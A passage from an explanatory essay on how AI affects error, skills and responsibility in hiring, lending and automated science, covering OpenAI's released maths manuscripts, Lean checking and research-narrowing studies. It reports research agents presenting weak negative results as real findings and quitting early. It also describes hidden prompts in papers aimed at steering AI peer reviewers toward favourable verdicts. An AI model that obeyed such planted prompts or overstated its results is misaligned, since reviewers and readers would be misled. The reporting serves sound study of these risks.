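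Even a correlation of 0.1 allows for very bad years. It could arise, for instance, if the error rate were 3.4% in 19 years out of 20 and 35% in the other, perhaps because a change in the economy had made the model's training data misleading. The model would make about 340 errors in a normal year and 3,500 in the bad one.

This difference grows with the number of decisions. With 100,000 decisions, the standard deviation falls to 0.07 points if errors are independent, but stays at 6.9 points if they have a correlation of 0.1. A large lender therefore can't assume that its errors will average out just because it makes many decisions.

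This counts as amplification only if 3,500 errors in one year do more harm than the same number spread over ten. They may, if they overwhelm the people who handle appeals or leave a whole town without credit. Otherwise the long-run harm per decision is the same. Errors with a common cause are also easier to notice. An auditor who could recognise the errors would find three or four in a random sample of 100 decisions from a normal year and about 35 in a sample from the bad one.

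The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption too. The pymetrics study found that rejections clustered on the same applicants, but it couldn't show how many of those rejections were errors.

### How the concerns can feed one another

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI weakens the skills that supervision requires. People who defer to a system get less practice at judging cases themselves, so they become worse at spotting its mistakes, which gives them less reason to question it.

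Missed errors also make software look more reliable than it is. If software is wrong in 5% of cases and a reviewer catches 60% of its errors, the reviewer sees it fail in 3% of cases. If the reviewer's catch rate drops to 10%, they see it fail in only 0.5%. The unchanged software appears six times as reliable, and the reviewer may pay even less attention to errors that seem this rare.

Homogenisation and responsibility gaps can make the cycle harder to escape. If every lender uses the same system, none of them employs experienced staff who work without it, so they have no one to compare it with. When an error comes to light, a lender that blames the reviewer may never look at the workload or the software.

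Mitchell and colleagues describe a further problem with AI agents. Developers often use people's approvals to train an agent's next version, and a tired user might approve any plan with a fluent summary. Training on those approvals would reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, making careful checking even less likely.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This answer is reasonable for agents but less convincing for a hiring score, which a recruiter can compare with the CV much as they would check a search result.

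The evidence for the separate links is stronger than the evidence for the whole cycle. Experiments show that people often follow wrong advice, but studies of doctors have produced conflicting results on whether skills decline. The closest to a complete example is the accounting firm that did not notice its staff had lost skills until it stopped using its software. No study has followed the same reviewers long enough to show that deference, skill loss and weaker checking each make the next worse.

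An organisation could break the cycle by measuring the software's error rate without relying on its regular reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating staff, having them do some work without AI, and planting errors for them to find. Reviewers who miss these errors could take a break or retrain. Some of these measures still work after a reviewer's judgement has declined, because they do not depend on the reviewer noticing the decline.

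### Models of shared knowledge

The economics paper *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a similar cycle for a whole society. It distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. In the model, knowledge of the case is useless without general knowledge. A doctor who studies a difficult case learns about the patient and adds a little to what everyone knows about the disease. The doctor benefits from making a better decision but gets no reward for adding to general knowledge.

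AI in this model gives accurate advice about the particular case. It improves the immediate decision but gives people less reason to work things out themselves, so they add less to general knowledge. If *X* is the stock of general knowledge, the stock in the next period, *X*′, is given by

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *λIe*) + Σ²

where *e* is each person's effort, *I* is the number of people who share what they learn, *λ* is how much their effort adds, and Σ² is how quickly the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete.

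Suppose Σ² is 0.1 and people's combined effort (*λIe*) adds 5 units. The stock then stays at 5. If AI permanently halves their effort, the stock falls to about 3.9 and stays there. General knowledge collapses only if people keep reducing their effort as the stock shrinks. They have reason to, because studying a particular case is less useful when general knowledge is poor.

The result depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how strongly people's effort responds to its reward. A self-reinforcing collapse is possible in the model only if the elasticity is above 4. At exactly 4, a 10% fall in the reward would reduce effort by about a third. Above 4, sufficiently accurate AI drives general knowledge to zero whatever its starting level, while less accurate AI does so only if general knowledge is already low. Below 4, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge but does not cause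 this collapse.

In the model, making AI more accurate therefore improves people's welfare up to a point and then reduces it. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes a policy based on this result. Governments would ban AI agents until general knowledge had recovered, then permanently limit the agents' accuracy.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that the paper presenting the model does not estimate the elasticity on which the collapse depends. Professional standards or curiosity could keep people learning even when AI gives them an answer. People might also spend the time they save on harder problems and add more to general knowledge than before.

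The best evidence for the model comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, questions fell by about a quarter compared with similar platforms. This fits the idea that people stop contributing to shared knowledge, but Kallel and El Louadi point out that the discussions may have moved to private chats and company websites.

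They also criticise the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer this with a version of their model in which AI generates some. The same problems arise unless the AI's contribution is a perfect substitute for people's, but some general knowledge remains after a collapse.

In a 2025 model by Ide, firms automate entry-level jobs, which slows long-term growth because beginners no longer pick up unwritten knowledge from experienced colleagues. This harm would build up over a generation, so a firm could measure real gains for years before the loss appeared.

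Wider coverage could help or hurt in these models. When more people can share what they have learned, general knowledge always grows and collapse becomes less likely. But Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, found that replacing several specialised AI systems with a single global one worsens learning on at least one subject. Both results can hold because people can share their findings widely without all relying on one system to combine them.

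These models fit medicine and programming better than hiring. Recruiters rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed, so their work may add little to general knowledge about who makes a good employee. If so, automating their work would destroy less of that knowledge.

### What one large system does better

A shared system can remove differences between officials' decisions. Suppose one loan officer refuses 10% of applicants and another refuses 40% of very similar ones. An applicant's chance of getting a loan depends heavily on which officer decides. Having one system decide both officers' cases would remove that difference, but the system could make the same mistake in every case. According to *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, it is easier to make decisions more consistent than to make them less biased.

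One system also takes less work to audit than many officials. A random sample of 1,000 decisions can measure a 5% error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, whether the system makes 100,000 decisions or a million. Auditing 100 officials to the same precision would mean checking 1,000 decisions for each, or 100,000 in total. An audit of the system would still have to look at particular jobs and groups, because totals can hide disparities in individual positions, as the pymetrics totals did.

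A vendor can then correct a fault once for all its customers, but whoever controls the system has to be willing to fix it. The Australian government kept using Robodebt's simple averaging method for more than four years.

Automated checks can also keep up with volumes that human reviewers can't. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together the systems caught 93 because they missed different errors. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. The study did not measure false alarms, which could cancel out much of the benefit if someone had to investigate each one.

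Finally, reviewers may be right to defer more to a system as it improves. In the example with ten times as many files, the share of wrong decisions would return to 2% if the software's error rate fell from 5% to about 2.2%, even with reviewers catching only 10% of its errors. Any further improvement would leave people better off than they were under careful review of the old software.

Large systems often have the data and money to make such improvements, so growth in volume need not lead to amplification. But the organisation could not tell from the reviewers' own records whether the software had improved, because reviewers who catch 10% of errors would record very few under either version. It would need an independent audit to know whether its staff were deferring to better software or had stopped noticing the software's mistakes.

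## Whether automated science has the same problems with error, skill and responsibility

Employers rarely learn whether the applicants they rejected would have done well. Scientists can find their errors more easily, because other people can check a proof or repeat an experiment. Automated science may therefore leave fewer errors hidden than automated hiring does. Whether it does depends on what the systems produce and whether anyone checks it.

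### What AI research systems do

Most AI research systems combine a large language model with software for searching the literature, running code, criticising drafts and keeping notes. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note that only a minority also control laboratory equipment. They add that in well-known cases, such as the search for new crystal structures, people still chose the problem, supplied the data and defined success.

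The best-known AI-written paper to meet a publication standard came from AI Scientist-v2, a system made by the company Sakana. It proposed ideas in machine learning, ran the experiments and wrote up the results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report that three of its manuscripts went through blind review at a 2025 workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed in advance. Another system, Zochi, produced a paper with human help on the manuscript and the replies to reviewers. Its developer says the main ACL conference on computational linguistics accepted the paper in 2025.

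AI agents can also run experiments on people. In *AUTO-PSYCH*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) had agents study which sequences of coin flips look more random to people. The agents wrote theories as computer programs, chose the sequences that would best distinguish between them, built an online experiment, recruited participants and analysed the answers. The researchers supplied the question, four starting theories from published research, a template for the experiment and the consent form. The researchers ran the process three times, with three rounds of 40 participants each time. In every run, the agents found a theory that fitted the data better than the starting theories, though in one run it was only slightly better.

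The largest release so far came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them written by a model it had not released. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family answers one problem, the model made progress that OpenAI thought worth publishing on about 9% of the problems. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

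### How science differs from hiring, lending and courts

| | Hiring | Lending | Recidivism prediction | Mathematics | Experimental science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has a personal claim against the result? | The applicant | The applicant | The defendant | Usually no one, except researchers whose work it used without credit | Usually no one at first, but later perhaps patients or others who relied on it |
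| Can someone repeat it? | Yes, but the job may be gone | Yes, another bank can assess the application | A higher court can review it, but can't give back time in jail | Yes, anyone who has the proof | Often, at a cost |
| Is the outcome known for rejected options? | No | No | Not for people kept in custody | Only if someone tries the problem again | Only if someone runs the experiment |
| Who checks? | A recruiter | A loan officer or risk analyst | A judge | Software such as Lean, and other mathematicians | Peer reviewers and other laboratories |
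| How soon do errors surface? | Wrongful rejections hardly ever do | Bad loans within months or years, wrongful refusals hardly ever | Mistaken releases within months or years, mistaken detentions hardly ever | Within seconds if a computer can check the proof, otherwise days to years | Months to years, if at all |

If these differences matter, hidden error should be a much smaller problem in mathematics than in hiring, with experimental science somewhere in between. Abandoning an idea also does not harm it, and another scientist can take it up years later.

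The selective labels problem remains, though, because scientists seldom publish their failures. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Raccuglia and colleagues, who trained a model on chemists' unpublished failed attempts to make new compounds. The trials the model selected did better than those experienced chemists chose. A system that learns only from published papers misses such failures.

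Automating science should erode skills in almost the same way as automating hiring, since scientists learn by doing research just as recruiters learn by reading applications. The effect on responsibility is harder to predict. A scientist who publishes a finding vouches for it, so responsibility is clearer than when a recruiter approves a score. But there is no rejected applicant to complain, so there may be less pressure on anyone to answer for a mistake.

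### Illusions of understanding

In a 2024 article in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argue that AI can give scientists an illusion of understanding, in which they believe they understand the world better than they do. For example, a scientist may mistake an AI system's accurate predictions for an explanation, or assume that the system has no point of view even though it reflects its training data and its developers' choices. Scientists may also believe they are exploring every testable idea when they are exploring only those that suit AI.

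Unlike automation bias, an illusion of understanding can occur when the machine is right. For example, one of the three coin-flip runs produced a theory that people compare a sequence with a mental picture of a typical random one. Another produced a theory that people add up evidence for randomness from each flip. The theories look quite different but make similar predictions. A scientist who had run the system only once might have concluded that it had discovered how people think, when a second run would have suggested something else.

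Scientists already rely on instruments, statistical software and other people's results that they do not fully understand. This is usually harmless because someone else understands them. An AI system might produce a result that no one understands, but even that creates no illusion of understanding as long as scientists admit they don't understand it. For example, a mathematician can accept that a theorem is true without claiming to know why.

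Many mathematicians have admitted that they could not understand OpenAI's manuscripts. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not follow a paper on one of his favourite problems. The colleague said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Experts who find a text unreadable are unlikely to overrate their understanding of it. That risk may be greater when the explanation is fluent, or when readers from other fields see only the conclusion.

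Messeri and Crockett argue for their claim but do not measure it. Researchers could test it by having an AI explain an experiment to scientists, asking them to predict what would happen if one condition changed, and comparing the accuracy of their predictions with their confidence.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean removes much of the need for a tireless human reviewer. It either accepts a proof or reports where the proof fails, usually within seconds, and it applies the same standard to every proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* explains that the main condition is that someone must translate the problem into Lean correctly. If the translation is wrong, Lean may accept a proof of a different statement. Epoch's set of 68 problems includes 18 that AI translated, and Epoch warns that these may contain errors. Still, reading a translated problem is far less work than reading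 a whole proof.

Without Lean, mathematicians have to check the argument themselves. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review. A day after releasing its manuscripts in October, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts, some to repair proofs or correct claims, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports.

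Accounts differ on who found the problem. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it, while Infobae cites a *Scientific American* report that experts had detected it. The three withdrawals are only 0.4% of the 722 papers, but they reflect errors found almost immediately, before mathematicians could have read most of the papers. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious, among the majority that lack a Lean proof.

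A successful Lean check can also give readers too much confidence in the written paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a simple example. The task is to prove that

*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1

They asked a chatbot to translate a faulty proof into Lean. The proof claimed that an expression equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², when it actually equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). At *x* = 0, for instance, the faulty version gives −1 and the correct one gives 1. The chatbot used the correct version in its translation, and Lean accepted the proof. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the written proof is still wrong.

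Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this sort in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI had announced the proof in September 2026 as a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. In one step, OpenAI's paper states that controlling four extra derivatives of a function is enough to establish a bound. The corresponding Lean code requires five, so the computer checked a weaker claim than the one in the paper.

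The Navier–Stokes paper may still be correct, and Bastounis and colleagues do not say that it is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But a mathematician who uses a step from the paper may be relying on something that no computer has checked. Believing that the Lean check covers that step would then be an illusion of the kind Messeri and Crockett describe.

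Lean also can't check whether a result is new or interesting. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", which are questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found existing solutions. The mathematician Thomas Bloom had listed the problems as "open" on his website only because he did not know of a solution. Bloom corrected the claim right away. A year later, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts in his field. He considered only seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

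None of these checks is possible while a proof is secret. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, rests on sound mathematics. The company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

### Findings that need an experiment

Bisht and colleagues contrast proofs with the search for new battery materials. A computer calculation takes hours and only roughly predicts whether a material will be stable. Making the material can take months, and scientists then have to interpret the result. An AI system that proposes materials can therefore produce claims much faster than anyone can test them.

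Making hypotheses easier to generate can also make a larger share of published findings false. Suppose scientists test 100 ideas, of which ten are true, with a test that detects 80% of true effects and wrongly reports 5% of false ones. They will report eight true findings and about 4.5 false ones, so 36% of their findings are false. An AI system then uses the same test on 1,000 less carefully chosen ideas, of which 20 are true. It will report 16 true findings and 49 false ones, so 75% are false. The system has doubled the number of true findings, but readers will have more trouble telling them from the false ones.

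These numbers are invented. The share of false findings would stay at 36% if the system chose its ideas as well as the scientists did, and a stricter test would also reduce false findings. But readers need to know how many ideas a system tried, because the same positive result is weaker evidence after 1,000 attempts than after one.

Proofs are different, because a valid proof is valid however many attempts failed before it. Sutherland still wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model did not solve, to help people judge how good the model is.

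Errors in published studies can last a long time. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* describes a May 2025 paper that reported large benefits for students. Other authors cited it hundreds of times before the publisher retracted it in 2026. This is only one case, and people wrote the paper, but an unreliable finding from an AI system would go through the same slow retraction process.

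Some experiments are much easier to repeat. Collecting the data for each round of the coin-flip study took between 25 and 48 minutes, so another team could rerun it the same day. Online psychology may therefore be closer to mathematics than to materials science in how quickly errors surface, if someone pays for the repetition. However, rerunning a badly designed experiment will reproduce its flaws.

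### What peer review catches

When scientists can't repeat an experiment, they rely heavily on peer review. Kirgis and colleagues argue that passing peer review is weak evidence that an AI system does good research. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tells reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments but not to verify every line. In 2014 and 2021, it had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

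A developer can take advantage of this randomness by submitting many papers and mentioning only those that are accepted. If a weak paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has an 89% chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Sakana's result does not have this problem in the same form, because we know that two of its three manuscripts fell short of acceptance.

In a more demanding test, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for running experiments. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions and knew the answers, then graded the results.

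The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of two and one out of six. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as real findings. They also finished early, with more than half the model budget unspent.

The problems remained even though other AI tools reviewed the agents' drafts. These tools raised many of the objections that the human authors later made and did not recommend acceptance in any of dozens of rounds, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Litvak's experiment with planted errors suggests that AI can find many mistakes in a paper, but this helps only if someone fixes them.

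The authors knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a small sample. A third run with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all of the same failures, so the choice of model or software probably does not explain them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

Bisht and colleagues mention similar weaknesses in other systems. In simulated research by Ding and Li, language models could extend known results a little but consistently failed to notice when they should have abandoned a hypothesis given the evidence. People do this too, but a laboratory with different assumptions may notice what another missed.

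Peer review becomes weaker still if reviewers hand their work to AI. One way to catch them is to hide an instruction in the paper, invisible to a person but readable by a chatbot, to include an odd phrase in the review. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) mentions that hidden prompts exposed AI-written reviews at a conference in this way. Authors can also hide prompts to get favourable reviews, and Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that prompts aimed at AI reviewers have appeared in published papers. A reviewer who pastes such a paper into a chatbot instead of reading it properly may end up endorsing the author's own verdict.

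### How scientists learn their trade

Junior researchers usually start with routine work, such as cleaning data, fixing code, repeating known calculations and searching the literature. This work moves the project forward and also teaches them what normal results look like and how experiments go wrong.

Bisht and colleagues point out that papers record little of this knowledge. An experienced chemist may know which published procedures need adjustments that nobody wrote down, or may sense that a result looks too clean without being able to explain why. A student who has seen only an agent's finished graphs can't compare a suspicious result with hundreds of messy measurements, as someone with more experience can.

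The results from Kirgis and colleagues suggest how this could become a problem. The agents could do the engineering but lacked judgement about which evidence would settle the question. A laboratory that used them for engineering would take away much of the work students start with and leave students with work they are not ready for. Bainbridge described the same pattern in factories.

This is an inference, because Kirgis and colleagues did not study students. The closest direct evidence is Shen and Tamkin's experiment, in which programmers who used AI to complete a task learned less about the code. No one seems to have run a similar test on trainee scientists, or compared experienced scientists' skills before and after they started using research agents.

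Mathematics students could also find it harder to get a suitable research problem. A doctoral student needs an unsolved problem that is neither trivial nor hopeless. According to Infobae, some questions in OpenAI's release were so specific that mathematicians doubted whether anyone at the company had thought of them. If AI systems solve many small problems like these, supervisors may have fewer to offer. But a student could learn a great deal by rewriting an unreadable AI proof so that people can follow it, which would also help other mathematicians.

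Some routine work is poor training. A student who spends a year repairing broken software may learn little about the subject. Faster experiments could also give students more practice at judging results. In each coin-flip run, data collection for the three rounds took less than two and a half hours in total, so a student could propose a theory and find out the same day if it fails.

A university could find out which effect is stronger by letting a random half of its new students use agents for their first project, then giving everyone a flawed analysis to check.

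### Who answers for an AI-produced finding

Journals hold human authors responsible for their papers. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, requires authors to contribute substantially to the work, help write or revise it, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for it. It does not allow chatbots as authors, because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy and originality. Conferences have adopted similar policies. For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors to disclose their use of language models and held authors and reviewers responsible for whatever they submitted.

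These rules leave less room for Matthias's responsibility gap than there is in hiring. A scientist may be unable to predict what an agent will find, but can always decide not to publish it. The recruiter in Maria's case had 72 seconds per applicant and a manager waiting for an answer. Few scientists have to publish a finding before they can check it, so one who publishes without checking is careless in the ordinary sense. If a scientist takes reasonable care and the finding is still false, there may be no one to blame, but this was true of honest mistakes long before AI. The scientist still has a duty to correct the record.

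An author can accept this responsibility without being able to fulfil it; for example, nobody can vouch for a proof of more than a thousand pages after skimming it. A junior researcher who signs a paper because the head of the laboratory wants it published quickly may also become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for someone else's decision.

OpenAI posted the manuscripts on GitHub, a code-sharing website, so the release did not have to meet any journal's rules. The company described them as "raw research data" and warned that some results might be wrong. This is more honest than presenting them as finished papers, but the release leaves much of the checking to mathematicians who had no say in its timing or size. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first.

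OpenAI is also the only source for some claims about how its model worked. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an independent advisory group had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind their results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI said nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but did not publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem. Sutherland says people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. Readers who don't know how the model found a theorem can still check the theorem, but not what it shows about the model's abilities.

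Other researchers may have a claim of their own. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. More than 8,000 mathematicians signed a statement criticising the company for announcing the result without taking the time to cite earlier work. These complaints could be valid even if the proof is correct, so a Lean check can't settle them. Mathematicians have also tried to agree on common standards. The Washington Post reports that more than 2,300 people have signed the Leiden Declaration, which sets out guidelines for using AI ethically and transparently.

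There have been few tests of who answers for false findings. After Bloom corrected the claim about the Erdős problems, the researchers who had made it admitted their mistake and deleted most of their posts. When OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts in 2026, its head of research, Dan Roberts, publicly confirmed it, and the company added a note to each manuscript explaining the gap in the proof. In both cases someone answered for the errors within days, partly because they were easy to demonstrate once found.

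Umeå University in Sweden received a report alleging that a recent book by Virginia Dignum, one of its professors of AI, contained references invented by AI. She denied that the references were fabricated and said she had made "ordinary editing mistakes". Retraction Watch reports that the national committee on research misconduct dismissed the case. Dignum, as the author, had to answer the allegation, and the rules on authorship would require this whether or not she had used AI.

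## Whether automated research narrows science

If AI leads scientists towards the same few ideas, science would miss discoveries even if everything they published were true. Checking their work for errors, as a mathematician can check an AI-written proof, would not reveal the ideas that nobody had.

### What sameness costs in research

When employers share an algorithm, they mostly change who gets a roughly fixed number of jobs, but the number of discoveries isn't fixed. Suppose ten laboratories are looking for a treatment and there are ten approaches, each with an independent 10% chance of working. An approach that works does so for every laboratory that tries it. If all ten laboratories try the same approach, there is a 10% chance that they find a treatment. If each tries a different one, there is about a 65% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.9¹⁰). On average one laboratory succeeds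 either way, but when ten laboratories find the same treatment, the result is worth little more than if one had found it.

An untried idea also leaves less evidence of a mistake than a rejected job applicant, who may do well in another job, because there is no record of a hypothesis that nobody proposed.

Some sameness is useful, because laboratories that work on the same problem can check and improve each other's results. The harm also depends on what is becoming more alike. Biologists and geologists who adopt the same statistical model use more similar methods, but their topics remain as different as before. The people doing research could become more alike if only rich laboratories can afford the best AI. *When AI Meets Science* (2026), which traces AI use in 46 fields from 1960 to 2024, suggests that AI could widen inequalities between countries in who produces research.

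### Papers that use AI

The best-known evidence of narrowing concerns the topics scientists study when they use AI as a tool. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and it identified 310,957, or 0.75%. Measured against experts' labels, the model's F1 score was 0.875, where 1 would mean that it found every AI paper and raised no false alarms. It could not detect AI use that authors didn't mention.

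Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. They also began leading research projects 1.37 years earlier.

To measure the range of topics, the researchers used software that represents each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, with similar papers close together. They measured roughly how widely a sample of papers was spread. The spread was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers, and it was smaller in all six sciences.

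Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same earlier work cited each other 22% less often when that work used AI. They call this result "lonely crowds", in which many scientists gather around a popular paper without engaging with one another. But the papers that cited any one AI paper covered a slightly wider area than those that cited a non-AI paper, so AI papers do not seem to inspire narrower research. The researchers think the narrowing more likely occurs because AI needs data, which draws scientists to topics that already have plenty.

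The 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers, not a fall over time, although Hao and colleagues write that AI "shrinks" the range of topics. If geologists published 1,000 papers on 50 topics and then added 100 AI papers on ten of those topics, the AI papers would cover a narrower range, but geology would still cover 50 topics. It would narrow only if geologists dropped other work to write the AI papers. The measure may also exaggerate the difference, because abstracts that all mention neural networks could look alike even if they are about different rocks.

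The gains to individual scientists are also hard to interpret. Hao and colleagues could identify AI users only from their papers, and scientists who write more papers have more chances to include one that uses AI. If AI appeared at random in 0.75% of everyone's papers, a scientist with three papers would have about a 2% chance of counting as an AI user, and one with 30 would have about a 20% chance. AI users would then look more productive even if AI had no effect. The advantage remained when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish causation.

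Scientists in crowded fields may also be quicker to adopt AI. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that, among 1.1 million papers, signs of language-model use were more common in crowded research areas. If AI users were already working in those areas, their work would look narrow even if AI had not narrowed it.

Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, analysed over a million publications and found that AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth on measures that combine novelty with citations. This is compatible with narrowing, because hundreds of papers could each apply AI to a subject in a way that is new compared with older research and still resemble one another.

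### Whether whole fields have narrowed

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly by comparing the same fields over time, using the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. For each year, it measures how much the terms in two papers differ on average.

In physics and mathematics, topics stayed as diverse as before. In computer science they became steadily more alike, but this began years before ChatGPT and seems to have slowed slightly since 2021. In the health and life sciences, papers became more similar much faster after 2022, but much of the similarity came from standard statements about licensing, data and authors' roles, which journals had increasingly adopted. Removing 105 such phrases eliminated most of the apparent narrowing.

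These results suggest that language models had not substantially narrowed these fields by 2025. The measure may miss smaller changes, because two randomly chosen papers share very few terms. A group of scientists could converge on one problem without changing the field's average much.

### Scientists who write with language models

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review). They estimated from the wording of each abstract whether a language model had helped to write it, and treated an author's first such abstract as the point when that author started writing with AI. Authors' output then rose by 36% in a repository used mainly for physics, mathematics and computing, 53% in one for biology and 60% in one for social science.

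Part of this rise comes from the way the researchers dated adoption. An author's first flagged paper had to follow a month with no flagged papers, and authors tend to post few or no papers in such months. Later months therefore look productive by comparison, even if nothing has changed. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) demonstrated this in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* by flagging every abstract that contained the word "data", "paper" or "find". These words don't indicate language-model use, but the test produced an average rise of about 45%, compared with 43% when they used a language-model detector.

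Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, acknowledge the problem but argue that it explains only part of the rise. When they used a comparison group with the same distortion, output still rose by about 7%, which they consider a minimum. They do not claim that AI caused the increase. Scientists who adopt language models therefore probably become more productive, but by less than the original figures suggest.

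The 2025 study also found that polished writing has become a poor guide to quality. More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of reaching a peer-reviewed journal or conference for papers written without AI, but a lower chance for papers written with it. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that reviewers may start to rely on authors' reputations and institutions instead, which would favour established researchers.

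Language models could also bring more people into research by making it easier to write in English. The estimated rise in output was 43–89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and 24–46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. But the distortion that Renault and colleagues identified grows with the share of papers flagged, so some of this gap may not be real if the detector flagged a larger share of the first group's papers.

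There is better evidence that AI broadens what scientists read. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023, people who reached the preprints through Bing opened books 26% more often, relative to people who came from Google. They also opened newer and less-cited work. This comparison does not require knowing when anyone adopted AI for writing. But scientists who read more widely can still choose the same questions as everyone else.

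Funders may push scientists towards similar questions. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) found that grant proposals from two large American universities were more likely to win funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) if they showed more signs of AI use, even among proposals by the same scientist. It found no such link for the National Science Foundation. Ding and colleagues cite evidence that AI-assisted NIH proposals also tend to be less distinctive. If so, competition for grants could favour similar proposals even if no scientist or official wants that.

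### Hypotheses from 26 models

The studies of papers show little about what happens when scientists ask AI for ideas. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, tested this using 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They gave 26 language models the question and background from each preprint, without the authors' own hypotheses, and had the models propose hypotheses. They then sent authors five of the proposals for their own paper. In total, 6,749 scientists provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt the idea. That is about one scientist for every 18 preprints, but respondents did not differ measurably from non-respondents.

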